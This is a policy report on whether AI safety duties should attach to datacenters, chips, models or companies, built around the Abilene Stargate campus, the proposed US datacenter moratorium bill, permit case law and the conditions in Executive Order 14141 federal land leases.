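# Regulating AI datacenters, chips or models: where safety duties should attach when the facility is built before its use is known

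## How an AI datacenter is paid for and built before its use is decided

An AI datacenter is a building or campus that houses specialised chips for training and running AI models, along with the power, cooling and networking equipment those chips need. The largest cost tens of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the launch note for the research group's public database, compares their power capacity to that of small countries. Investors pay for these sites, and local officials approve them, years before anyone knows which models they will train or run. This makes it hard for lawmakers to decide whether safety duties, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or guarding it against theft, should attach to the site, the chips, the trained model, the company behind it, or some combination.

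Compute is the amount of calculation that chips do, or their capacity to do it. FLOP (floating-point operations) measures the total number of calculations, such as those used to train a model, while FLOP/s measures how many the hardware can do per second. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one job, and its workload is the work it is doing at a given time. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially improves a model. It produces the model weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, although each law defines the term differently.

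Four parties also need separate names. The owner holds title to the site, the operator runs it, the tenant rents its capacity, and the developer builds the model. (The property trade uses "developer" for firms that put up buildings. "Builder" avoids the confusion.)

### Abilene, from Bitcoin to Stargate

The campus outside Abilene, Texas, is the flagship of Stargate, the datacenter programme that OpenAI leads with the cloud company Oracle. The city and the surrounding county approved the campus, subject to final negotiations, in December 2021, eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lancium, a Houston energy company, had proposed it for a site of about 800 acres. According to the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021), the campus would host Bitcoin mining and "other energy-intensive applications". It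 would draw 200 megawatts (MW) at first, with room to grow past a gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW). Lancium and its customers planned to invest $2.4 billion over 20 years.

Power came next, well before any AI tenant. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which reconstructs the project from satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements, reports that Lancium built a 200 MW substation in 2022 and expanded it in 2024. A second substation, of 1 GW, followed. Crews began clearing land for the first two AI buildings around the end of May 2024. The builder, Crusoe, had started in 2018 as a cryptocurrency miner. It named no tenant when it announced its plans that June, according to Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing*. In July, Crusoe (2024) said that each building would be able to run up to 100,000 chips on a single network, for both training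 and inference.

The money came in stages. In October 2024 Crusoe formed a $3.4 billion joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl and a small datacenter firm, Primary Digital Infrastructure, to fund the first two buildings, according to Paul Hastings (2024), the law firm that advised Crusoe. JPMorgan then lent $2.3 billion for construction (Commercial Observer, *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project*, 2025). In March 2025 local authorities approved an expansion to as many as eight buildings, though the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) noted that not all the companies involved had formally announced their part. Two months later, a group of lenders led by JPMorgan provided another $7.1 billion (Commercial Observer, *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development*, 2025). By then, debt and equity for the buildings totaled about $15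 billion.

The chips were a separate and larger purchase. TechSpot put Oracle's commitment to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, at about $40 billion. That is more than Epoch AI's $31.2 billion estimate for the capital cost of the finished campus, so these totals are better read as rough magnitudes.

Oracle began receiving the first racks in June 2025, and Epoch AI dates full operation of Building 1 to about 26 September, 16 months after the land clearing and three years and nine months after the county's approval. Building 2 followed in December 2025 and Buildings 3 and 4 in May 2026. On 10 September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings had been handed over to the customer. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were working by about 1 November, bringing the campus to 824 MW of power for computing equipment and computing capacity equivalent to about a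 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit of comparison.

The intended occupant changed more than once during construction. Elon Musk's xAI withdrew from the site and Microsoft declined to take on the lease, according to press accounts collected by the technology writer Siegler. For a time, the plan was for Oracle to lease the buildings and pass them on to Microsoft for OpenAI's use, but Data Center Dynamics reports that the Stargate announcement of January 2025 superseded this plan.

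The expected tenant also changed in an expansion next door. From the middle of 2025, Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI discussed expanding the campus to about 2 GW. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the talks collapsed over financing and OpenAI's frequently changing forecasts of its needs, and that Nvidia then paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped court Meta as a replacement, partly to keep a rival's chips out of the buildings. The space went to Microsoft instead. O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, reported that Microsoft would take two new buildings with their own 900 MW power plant. An official who reviewed the expansion in January 2026 could have misidentified its eventual user even after inspecting every drawing.

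At Abilene, it is also unclear which company counts as the "owner". Lancium controls the land, which Crusoe holds on a ground lease. Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, writes that Lancium's part "begins and ends" with land and power. The joint venture financed the buildings, and Crusoe designed, built and manages them, so Crusoe is the operator. Oracle is the tenant and owns the chips. OpenAI, the developer, owns none of the land, buildings or chips. Companies combine these roles differently elsewhere. SpaceX, which trains frontier models itself, now rents datacenter capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing includes plans for its own datacenters, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. A statute that puts a duty on "the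 owner of the datacenter" would therefore apply to a land company in one place and a frontier developer in another.

### One set of chips, several uses

Bisnow described Abilene in 2025 as the future site of the world's largest training cluster, but Insurance Journal reported that OpenAI uses the servers there both to train its products and to deploy them. The same chips can be used for a training run at night and to serve users the next morning, with only a change in software and scheduling.

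The limits on switching computing capacity between uses are mostly contractual. Developers sell some access to their models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may lack operational control over that capacity and so be unable to move it to research. Training and inference are also less technically distinct than they were. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, much of the computation goes to generating the attempts, which is inference.

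Developers rarely disclose how they divide their compute, but share listings have forced some disclosures. Anthropic's filing shows that it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of this went to research and development and that, by estimate, less than a third went to serving customers.

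AI companies spend most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs. The shares were 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies whose totals come from their own listing documents. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and models that were never released.

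These estimates have wide margins of error. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, and the training compute of one of those is largely a guess. The percentages are also shares of spending, and final runs probably make up a larger share of the calculations performed, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Still, the pattern held across companies of very different sizes. A duty that begins only with the final training run of a released model therefore leaves out most of what a developer's research clusters do, including the experiments in which a new capability may first appear.

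A duty on every large site would apply too broadly. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest belongs to or serves companies that train nothing near the frontier.

### From megawatts to training time

Local officials deal in megawatts, and AI laws often deal in FLOP. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, cite two such lines: 10^26 operations in the US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, and 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. Converting one unit into the other takes three steps:

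- chips = site power ÷ power per installed chip
- working speed = chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice
- training time = FLOP required ÷ working speed

A 100 MW site that needs 1.4 kW per installed chip would hold about 71,000 chips. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and runs at 40% of it, the site would perform about 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At that speed, 10^26 FLOP would take 3.5 million seconds, or about 40 days.

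The chips at Abilene are faster. Epoch AI estimates that Building 1 has 103 MW of electrical power for about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, equivalent to 127,000 H100s. That is roughly 2.1 kW and 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. On the same 40% assumption, 100 MW of these chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 24 days.

The estimate of 24 days depends heavily on its assumptions. The 103 MW covers only the computing equipment, whereas the capacity of the whole campus is usually given as 1.2 GW, compared with 824 MW for computing. If the law counted the whole site's power, 100 MW would support about 33,000 chips and the run would take 35 days. Utilisation matters as much. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for the main phase of training and less for reinforcement learning, and at 20% the run would take 47 days. Lower-precision arithmetic would shorten the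 run, since the chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast.

These details matter little at this scale. If a single run could use all eight buildings at 40% utilization, it would pass 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^26 in under three days. A 10 MW site with the same chips would also reach 10^26, but it would need about eight months. Power determines how quickly a site can cross a training threshold, but not whether it ever will, so a law that uses megawatts as a proxy for dangerous training has to assume how long a run will last.

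### What outsiders can see

Still, governments can find and count compute more easily than any other input to AI. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy and move without leaving a physical trace. Heim and colleagues argue that compute differs in four ways. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power, so it is hard to hide. Chips are physical goods, so a government can keep them from a particular buyer. It can also count them and measure their speed. And very few companies can design or manufacture the most advanced chips, so regulators have only a few firms to deal with.

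Abilene supports the point about detection, because Epoch AI, a small research group, used public material to follow one of the world's largest computing projects there almost building by building. It dated the buildings from filings to a Texas regulator and from signs such as rooftop chillers, gas turbines and the number of cars parked outside. In September 2026 Oracle gave a figure of 618 MW for six buildings, exactly six times the 103 MW per building that Crusoe had reported earlier.

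Satellites show a datacenter's capacity, but its workload is visible only from inside, and only partly. Heim and colleagues note that an operator typically knows how many chips a customer uses, which type, and when, as well as how much internet traffic the cluster handles. Serving a model to the public requires constant traffic, while training mostly reads data stored on site. Traffic levels may therefore be enough to tell whether a cluster is serving the public. They would hardly distinguish a final training run from a month of experiments, because both can proceed with little outside traffic. Cloud operators could report this information to a government if the law required it.

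Counting compute also misses some risks. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, needed fewer than 10^23 operations to train, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. A small model with a dangerous speciality could take just as little compute to train, and algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute needed for any given ability.

### Four kinds of rule

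A legal duty's trigger is the fact that brings it into force. A compute threshold is a trigger set as an amount of compute, either the compute used to train a model (in FLOP) or the capacity of a cluster (in FLOP/s). Rules fall into four kinds, depending on what the duty attaches to. At Abilene, the four kinds would have applied to different companies on different dates.

| Kind of rule | Attaches to | Possible trigger | Who would comply at Abilene | When it could first apply |
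|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility rule | A site | Power demand, a building permit | Lancium, Crusoe and its partners | December 2021, at local approval |
| Chip rule | A chip | Speed, sale, export | Nvidia as seller, Oracle as buyer | By June 2025, at the first deliveries |
| Model rule | A trained model | Training compute, measured abilities | OpenAI | From about September 2025, with the first workloads |
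| Company rule | A firm | Revenue, spending on compute | OpenAI, wherever it trains | At any time, regardless of the site |

The duty may only require a company to report or disclose something, or it may require a licence, an official approval without which the activity is unlawful.

The facility rule is the only one of the four that a government could have applied to Abilene before the money was committed. Its weakness is that it would have applied to Lancium, which could make promises about land, noise, water or physical security but could not promise to test a model, because it would never have one. OpenAI could make that promise, but it was not an applicant in 2021. It also has more than half a dozen other US sites under development, and when it gave up the Abilene expansion, it said it would put the capacity elsewhere. A strict condition on one campus could lead it to do the same again.

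Some combination looks more promising, and Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops on frontier AI in 2023, proposed one. A few companies run the large clusters used to train frontier models, so they thought it relatively simple to place requirements on those companies. They suggested that these requirements could help identify which models developers' own duties apply to. They wanted the infrastructure duties kept light because heavy ones might push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, which would be much harder to regulate.

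### The timing problem

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, government can change it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, industry and the public have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

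In December 2021, the city of Abilene and its county could have refused the project or attached almost any lawful condition to it, but as far as they knew, a company wanted to mine Bitcoin. A condition about frontier models would have made no sense to them, and the body promoting the project was responsible for attracting investment to the area. By September 2025, the first building was operating and there was a workload to ask about. But financiers had already put together $15 billion for the buildings, and Oracle had committed to tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Closing the site then would have hurt lenders, a tenant and a county counting on the tax revenue, regardless of what a regulator had learned about the models inside.

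The dilemma is more acute for some parts of an AI datacenter than for others. Concrete, substations and debt are hard to undo, but the workload can change overnight, and a government with the legal power to stop a training run could use it in the building's tenth year as well as in its first. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that remain easy to correct. On that view, the parts that are hard to undo are a poor place to attach all the safety duties, because the danger comes from the workload, which stays adjustable for much longer.

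A government will not learn how an AI datacenter is being used just by waiting; some company has to be under a duty to report it. In the second half of his dilemma, Collingridge expected knowledge to arrive with experience, too late but visibly, as it does when a chemical works has an accident that is hard to hide from the neighbours. At Abilene, outsiders in late 2026 can estimate the number of chips, their speed and their power supply, but cannot tell which model is training there in a given week.

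## Building permits and the proposed US moratorium on AI datacenters

Several public bodies must approve an AI datacenter. A city or county decides whether it can be built on the site, a state agency usually regulates air pollution from its turbines and backup generators, and utilities and their regulators settle how the site gets power and who pays for new lines. Each mainly considers how the building will affect the people and places around it.

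### What the law requires of a new site

Much of the recent lawmaking is about who pays for the electricity grid. President Trump signed the newest federal law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), on 3 December 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). The House passed it by 249 votes to 176, and its main purpose is to speed up approval of large energy projects (Boudreaux, *Federal bill boosting energy grid, data center buildout heads to Trump's desk*, 2026).

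The law's main new duty for datacenters is financial. Federal regulators must make large datacenters cover their electricity costs and the grid upgrades they need, and utilities must separately report their electricity sales to datacenters, according to the sponsor's fact sheet, as described in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). Utilities will charge datacenters more for transmission and use the extra money to lower other customers' charges. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), a consultants' analysis, estimates that datacenters could pay $55 billion in transmission costs this way, $35 billion more than under earlier policy. *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026), which presents the climate group Evergreen Action's case for the law, says that households will not have to cover the costs if a datacenter closes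 or never opens, and that the federal government will give communities technical help in judging proposals.

Critics Cha and Kircher (2026) told congressional staff in *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits* that the law would speed up datacenter building but do little or nothing to lower electricity bills. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) found that both sides exaggerate. None of the datacenter duties that the law's supporters or critics describe concerns the models a site will train; a transmission charge, for example, does not depend on what the chips are used for.

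States are also acting on power costs. More of them are adopting large-load tariffs, which are special rates and contract terms for very big electricity customers (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). California's governor signed seven datacenter bills on 21 September 2026. The state regulates frontier models through a separate statute that applies to their developers.

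Environmental review does not cover the safety of models that may later be trained in a datacenter. California's review law covers a project's effects on the physical environment, and the state's guidelines do not count economic or social effects as environmental ones. The federal counterpart, the National Environmental Policy Act, applies only where a federal agency has a decision to make, and many datacenters on private land need no federal decision. Even where the act applies, agencies can leave out the effects of separate projects. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court held that an agency approving a railway in Utah did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage, because those were separate projects. An agency reviewing a datacenter's power line could use the same reasoning to leave out a model that someone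 may later train there. The federal government did try to set conditions on future models, but it used leases of its own land rather than permits.

Some local governments have temporarily stopped approving datacenters. By March 2026, more than 100 communities had enacted moratoria and 12 states were considering statewide ones, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. In Socorro County, New Mexico, commissioners unanimously approved a one-year moratorium after the company behind a very large proposal withdrew. The county wanted time to develop safeguards, according to the office of Gabe Vasquez, a local congressman who opposed the project. Local moratoria give officials time to write rules about land, water and power, whereas the federal bill would use a moratorium to obtain rules about AI itself.

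### The moratorium bill, clause by clause

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced S. 4214 on 25 March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June with 14 other Democrats. The legislative tracker LegiScan lists the two as the same bill on its page *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The details below come from the Senate text, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

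The bill defines an AI datacenter as buildings and equipment on a single site, or on adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites, under common ownership or operation. The site must also meet one of two tests:

- **Use:** it develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase that the bill does not define.
- **Design:** its maximum rated capacity or peak load is over 20 MW, and it can either deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack or cool individual components with liquid.

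An official can apply the design test to drawings before anyone has named a tenant, so the test works when a facility's use is still unknown. It would also have worked on some sites that no one originally intended for AI. Bitcoin miners often submerge their machines in liquid, so the 200 MW campus that Lancium proposed at Abilene in 2021 might have qualified. However, the test also covers some scientific supercomputers and cryptocurrency mines that will never train a frontier model.

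Builders could also avoid the design test, whatever the size of the site, by putting one older server in each rack and cooling it with air. A rack of the GB200 chips at Abilene draws roughly 120 kW, far above the test's limit, but one of Nvidia's older eight-chip H100 servers draws about 10 kW. The site might meet the use test once a tenant moved in, but the building would be finished by then, and the bill restricts only construction and upgrading. A court could close this gap by reading "used" to include intended use, though that would bring back the problem of proving what a builder intends.

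Under the bill, construction or upgrading of AI datacenters could not "commence or proceed" from the day of enactment, so work already under way would have to stop. The moratorium has no end date and no exception for projects with permits. If Congress had passed the bill on the day Sanders introduced it, two of the eight buildings at Abilene would have been running and the other six would have stood unfinished. The bill does not define "upgrading". It counts server racks as part of the datacenter, so replacing old chips with faster ones in a finished building may also be an upgrade.

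The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met three sets of requirements and expressly ended it:

- The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- The economic gains of AI and robotics would have to benefit workers, through policies to prevent job losses and to share the companies' wealth with the public.
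- Future datacenters would have to avoid raising electricity bills or harming the environment, create union jobs and receive no subsidies. Affected communities would have the power to reject them.

Only the first of these is a model rule. "Safe and effective" is the US legal standard for new drugs, but the bill names no agency to apply it to AI, no tests, and no threshold of compute or ability below which a product is exempt. It leaves these to a later law. Other bills in Congress propose actual approval systems. The requirement also applies only at release, so it would not cover the experiments and unreleased models that take up much of a developer's compute, even if a company trained a dangerous model and used it internally.

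One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later Congress could end the moratorium with a one-line statute that met none of the listed requirements. The bill would still change what happens if Congress passes no AI law. At present, construction continues in that case, but under the moratorium it would stay frozen, which would give companies that want to build a strong reason to press for a law.

Companies could not end the halt by meeting a requirement, as they can with an ordinary permit condition, because only Congress could lift the ban. Even if OpenAI tested its models for every known danger, Crusoe would still be unable to build. The bill sets no fine for breaking the ban, but the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance.

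The Secretary would also publish a quarterly report on every AI datacenter. It would cover financing, water, energy, emissions, wastewater, cooling chemicals, noise, wages, jobs and agreements on land or utilities, along with a certificate that the site had used no public subsidies. It would not have to include the number of chips, the names of tenants or the workload. If the moratorium lasted two years, the reports would therefore contain almost nothing about what the existing clusters were training.

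### The export clause

The bill's last section is a chip rule that would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of computing hardware to countries without laws "comparable" to those that would end the moratorium. The ban would apply to hardware for AI datacenters or for any other large-scale training or use of AI models. It would also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. The bill defines computing hardware as semiconductors and any product containing integrated circuits, including networking equipment and data storage, and sets no minimum speed.

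Sanders's office says the export clause is meant to stop a global race. To qualify, a country would need laws comparable to pre-release approval, measures against job displacement, wealth sharing and the datacenter conditions. The United States would not have such laws on the day the ban took effect, and it is hard to think of an ally that would. At first, the clause would probably work as a near-total ban on exports of American AI hardware. Ending the domestic halt would not end the export restrictions, because the export section has no expiry provision of its own.

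### The 20 MW line in training time

The conversion from the first section shows how much training a site at the 20 MW line could do. The bill measures the capacity or peak load of the whole site, so the power for cooling and other equipment counts as well as the power for chips. At Abilene that comes to about 3 kW per chip. Keeping the same chips and the assumption that they reach 40% of their peak speed:

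- chips = 20 MW ÷ 3 kW ≈ 6,700
- working speed = 6,700 × 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s
- time to 10^25 FLOP ≈ 17 days
- time to 10^26 FLOP ≈ 174 days, or just under six months

A site just below the line could cross the European threshold within a few weeks and, at 20% of peak speed, the threshold in the revoked US order in nearly a year. It could train a model like AlphaFold 2 in about four hours. The line is a fairly good way to tell large construction projects from small ones, but not to tell whether the training done there is dangerous.

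The bill is harder to justify when new sites are compared with existing ones. The moratorium would block a new 21 MW liquid-cooled site that would need months to reach 10^26 FLOP, but it would leave the finished Abilene campus running, which could reach that total in under three days. The bill would not stop OpenAI from switching chips at Abilene from serving customers to training a larger model. Firms that already had capacity would also gain an advantage over newcomers that still had to build.

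### Arguments for and against a halt

Sanders argues that Congress is far behind the technology and that a pause would "give democracy a chance to catch up". Ocasio-Cortez blames the absence of federal law for existing harms, including AI-assisted surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills. The bill's findings also cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

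Those arguments support regulating AI, but they don't by themselves justify stopping construction. The best argument for stopping it is that construction is hard to hide, whereas a ban on training would need inspectors inside every cluster. A construction ban would also slow growth in the total compute available for experiments, which a threshold on individual training runs would not do. The ban would slow AI progress less, and so improve safety less, if developers can get similar gains from better algorithms on the chips they already have.

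The sponsors also quote the heads of two AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. The export clause partly addresses that condition. It could deny American hardware to countries that did not pause, but could not remove chips already abroad or stop China from using its own.

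Martin Heinrich, a Democratic senator from New Mexico and a sponsor of BAAJA, objects that a moratorium on datacenters would "simply push them to the places with the lowest standards", according to E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*. This is a serious problem for local moratoria, because a company blocked in Socorro County can apply in another county, where the community may have less power to resist. A national moratorium would prevent this, and its export clause would make it harder to build abroad. But a US developer could still rent finished datacenters in other countries, because the moratorium bill restricts only shipments of hardware.

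Supporters of a halt consider narrower measures inadequate. Food & Water Watch, a campaign group that works with Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, rejected a bill on electricity costs, saying "This is not it", as E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill* reported. The group's policy director wanted a comprehensive framework to protect communities from datacenters. That goal concerns sites, and a voter worried about electricity bills or noise might be content with a moratorium that led to better siting rules but no rules on models. The coalition behind the moratorium bill is broad partly because its members want different things from it.

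### After the November 2026 elections

Before the midterm elections, Heatmap's polling found that 71% of Americans would oppose a datacenter near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. Democrats then won a large House majority and control of the Senate. On 17 November, current and incoming House Democrats held a press conference to demand the moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new data centers* (2026). They included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that sets the terms of House debates, and Chellie Pingree, who is in line to chair a spending subcommittee.

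Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee now holding H.R. 9442, said before the elections that he would consider a moratorium if Congress failed to pass federal guardrails. His approach would use the threat of a moratorium to get a law passed, whereas the Sanders bill would impose the moratorium first.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has also called for a moratorium. In February 2026 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced legislation to keep datacenters' energy costs off consumers' bills, as Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026) reported. In November he was one of two Republican senators to vote against BAAJA.

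The moratorium still faces large obstacles. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. A new version would ordinarily need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Fifteen Senate Democrats, including their leader Chuck Schumer, have just voted for BAAJA. President Trump wants more datacenters and could veto a moratorium. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

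### Permit conditions and local effects

A state or city might try to use its own permits to regulate model safety without waiting for Congress. For example, it could approve a datacenter only if the builder promised that every future tenant would test its models for dangerous abilities. But the Constitution limits what governments may demand in return for a permit, and the Supreme Court set out those limits mainly in three cases about much smaller buildings.

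In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a beach bungalow with a larger house. The commission argued that the house would block the view of the ocean from the road, and it approved the project on condition that the couple let the public walk across their beach. The Supreme Court struck the condition down. Letting people walk along the beach would not restore the view from the road, so the condition lacked an "essential nexus" with the harm the commission had identified.

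*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on how much a city can demand in return for a permit. A shop owner in Oregon wanted to enlarge her store and pave its car park, and the city asked for land for flood control and a cycle path. Both demands had some connection to the project, but the Court also required "rough proportionality" between the demand and the project's effects, and it required the city to make an individual finding. A later case extended these tests to demands for money. *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) concerned a traffic fee of about $23,000 on a single manufactured home. The Court held that a condition is not exempt from the tests just because a legislature imposed it on everyone.

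Charges for a substation or a water main are easy to defend because officials can measure what the datacenter will use. A fee to fund national testing of AI models would be much harder to defend. The harm from a dangerous model would not fall mainly on Abilene, and the city could not have made an individual finding about the models in 2021, when no one had designed them or chosen the tenant. A requirement to give public researchers free computing time would face the same difficulty.

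A court might decide that *Nollan* and *Dolan* do not apply to a plain duty to test models, because it takes neither land nor money from the builder. The builder would then argue that the city had exceeded its authority. Cities and counties have only the powers that their state gives them, and zoning laws generally give them power over the use of land. Model testing has little to do with land-use concerns such as building height, traffic and noise. A state legislature could grant a wider power, but a legislature willing to do that could instead put the duty directly on the model developer, without using the building permit.

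The most promising use of a permit is to require inspections. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court said that a government may require access for health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit if the demand meets the tests of connection and proportion. A law whose stated purpose is to find large training clusters could plausibly require an operator to let inspectors count its chips. That duty would attach to the site, and the operator could perform it.

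### Builders who have already relied on a permit

Timing creates a second limit. Under the doctrine of vested rights, a builder who has relied on a valid permit may finish the project under the existing rules even if the local government later changes them. States differ on when this protection begins. In California, the builder must have done substantial work and taken on substantial liabilities in good faith under a permit. In *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), the state's Supreme Court ruled against a company that had spent more than $2 million preparing land but had no building permit. Texas protects builders much earlier. With some exceptions, its statute holds a project to the local rules in force when the builder files the first permit application.

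For a campus built in stages, the Texas rule could fix the local requirements years before an AI company became involved. If Abilene had written a model-safety condition in 2025, the builder could have argued that the condition did not apply to a project that began in 2021. The city would have had to show that this was now a different project, or that an exception applied.

State vested-rights rules do not bind Congress, so they would not block S. 4214. The Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property, would still apply. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium was not automatically a taking. Courts consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. But the Court suggested that moratoria lasting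 more than a year may deserve special scepticism, and S. 4214 has no time limit. A company with half-finished buildings and billions of dollars in construction loans would have a stronger claim than one with undeveloped land.

Congress could reduce claims against the government from builders and lenders by exempting projects that already had permits and financing. The moratorium would then do little at first, because most sites due to open over the next couple of years would be exempt. Stopping those projects too would make the moratorium take effect sooner but expose the government to large claims.

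Vested rights cover completing a building and putting it to its approved use, but they do not exempt a tenant's model training from later safety laws. A legislature could leave a ten-year-old datacenter's permit unchanged and still require testing from the developer using the building, provided that the duty applied to the developer's work on the model.

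## Leases of federal land that carried conditions on future models

When the federal government leases out its own land, it can choose its tenants and ask them for promises that a city could not ask for when issuing a building permit on someone else's land. In January 2025, President Biden tried to use this power to set conditions on AI models that nobody had built yet.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments to each find at least three sites on their own land, if possible, and lease them to companies that would build AI datacenters and clean power plants. The departments were to invite proposals by the end of March and choose winners by the end of June. Construction was to start by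 January 2026, with full operation by the end of 2027. The leases would impose duties covering whatever models the site later housed, so the departments did not have to know in advance which models they would be.

### A definition that moves with the technology

The order was aimed at the "frontier AI data center", meaning a site "capable of being used to develop, within a reasonable time frame," a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art at the time of its development. The comparison could be based on either the model's performance or the computing resources used to develop it.

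Like the design test in the moratorium bill, this test applies before a site has a tenant, and a builder could not avoid it by promising only to serve customers. It also contains no figure in megawatts or FLOP that would go out of date. The performance alternative covers a site that could train an unusually efficient model with less compute than rival models used.

The drawback is uncertainty, because the order did not define a "reasonable time frame". The 100 MW site in the first section's example could reach 10^26 FLOP in 35 days. If the largest training runs of the day used 10^27 FLOP, that site would need nearly a year to match them, and the full Abilene campus would need about a month. At 10^28 FLOP, the site would need almost ten years and the campus about ten months. A site could therefore count as a frontier datacenter when the company signed the lease and stop counting a few years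 later, unless the owner replaced the chips. The order did not specify whether the duties would then lapse, so the lease would have had to specify this.

### What companies would have promised

To apply for a lease, companies had to submit a plan for the frontier training to be done at the site and a plan for the site's security, including controls on people and materials entering. When choosing among applicants, the departments would consider how well the applicant or its partners would run the training, their safety and security measures, and their plans for commercialising the resulting model weights.

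A builder would have struggled to write a convincing training plan without a committed developer, so the order would probably have involved developers earlier than usual. But such plans quickly become outdated. A plan for Abilene written in 2021 would have described Bitcoin mining, and one written in 2024 could have named the wrong AI company. The order did not expressly require a new plan when the tenant changed.

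The other conditions were to go into the lease or a related contract:

- **Security:** Companies had to follow cyber, physical and supply-chain security standards that the Commerce Department would select. These covered model weights that anyone developed, used or stored at the site.
- **Evaluation:** Owners and operators had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the Commerce Department. It would "facilitate" evaluations of models that anyone developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site, to assess national-security and other significant risks.
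- **Investors:** Companies had to report who was putting money into the site or into the models operating there. The departments could make them limit or exclude an investor on national-security grounds.
- **Government use:** Companies had to help with regular assessments of what models developed at the site meant for national security, and offer the government access to those models on terms no worse than market rates.

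The evaluation condition was the broadest because it covered models that were only run at the site. If a developer trained a model on a private campus and served it to customers from a federal site, the institute would still have a claim to test it. Copies of a model are identical, so the government could learn about all of them by testing one. A developer that used federal land for even a small part of its business could therefore have made its main model subject to evaluation.

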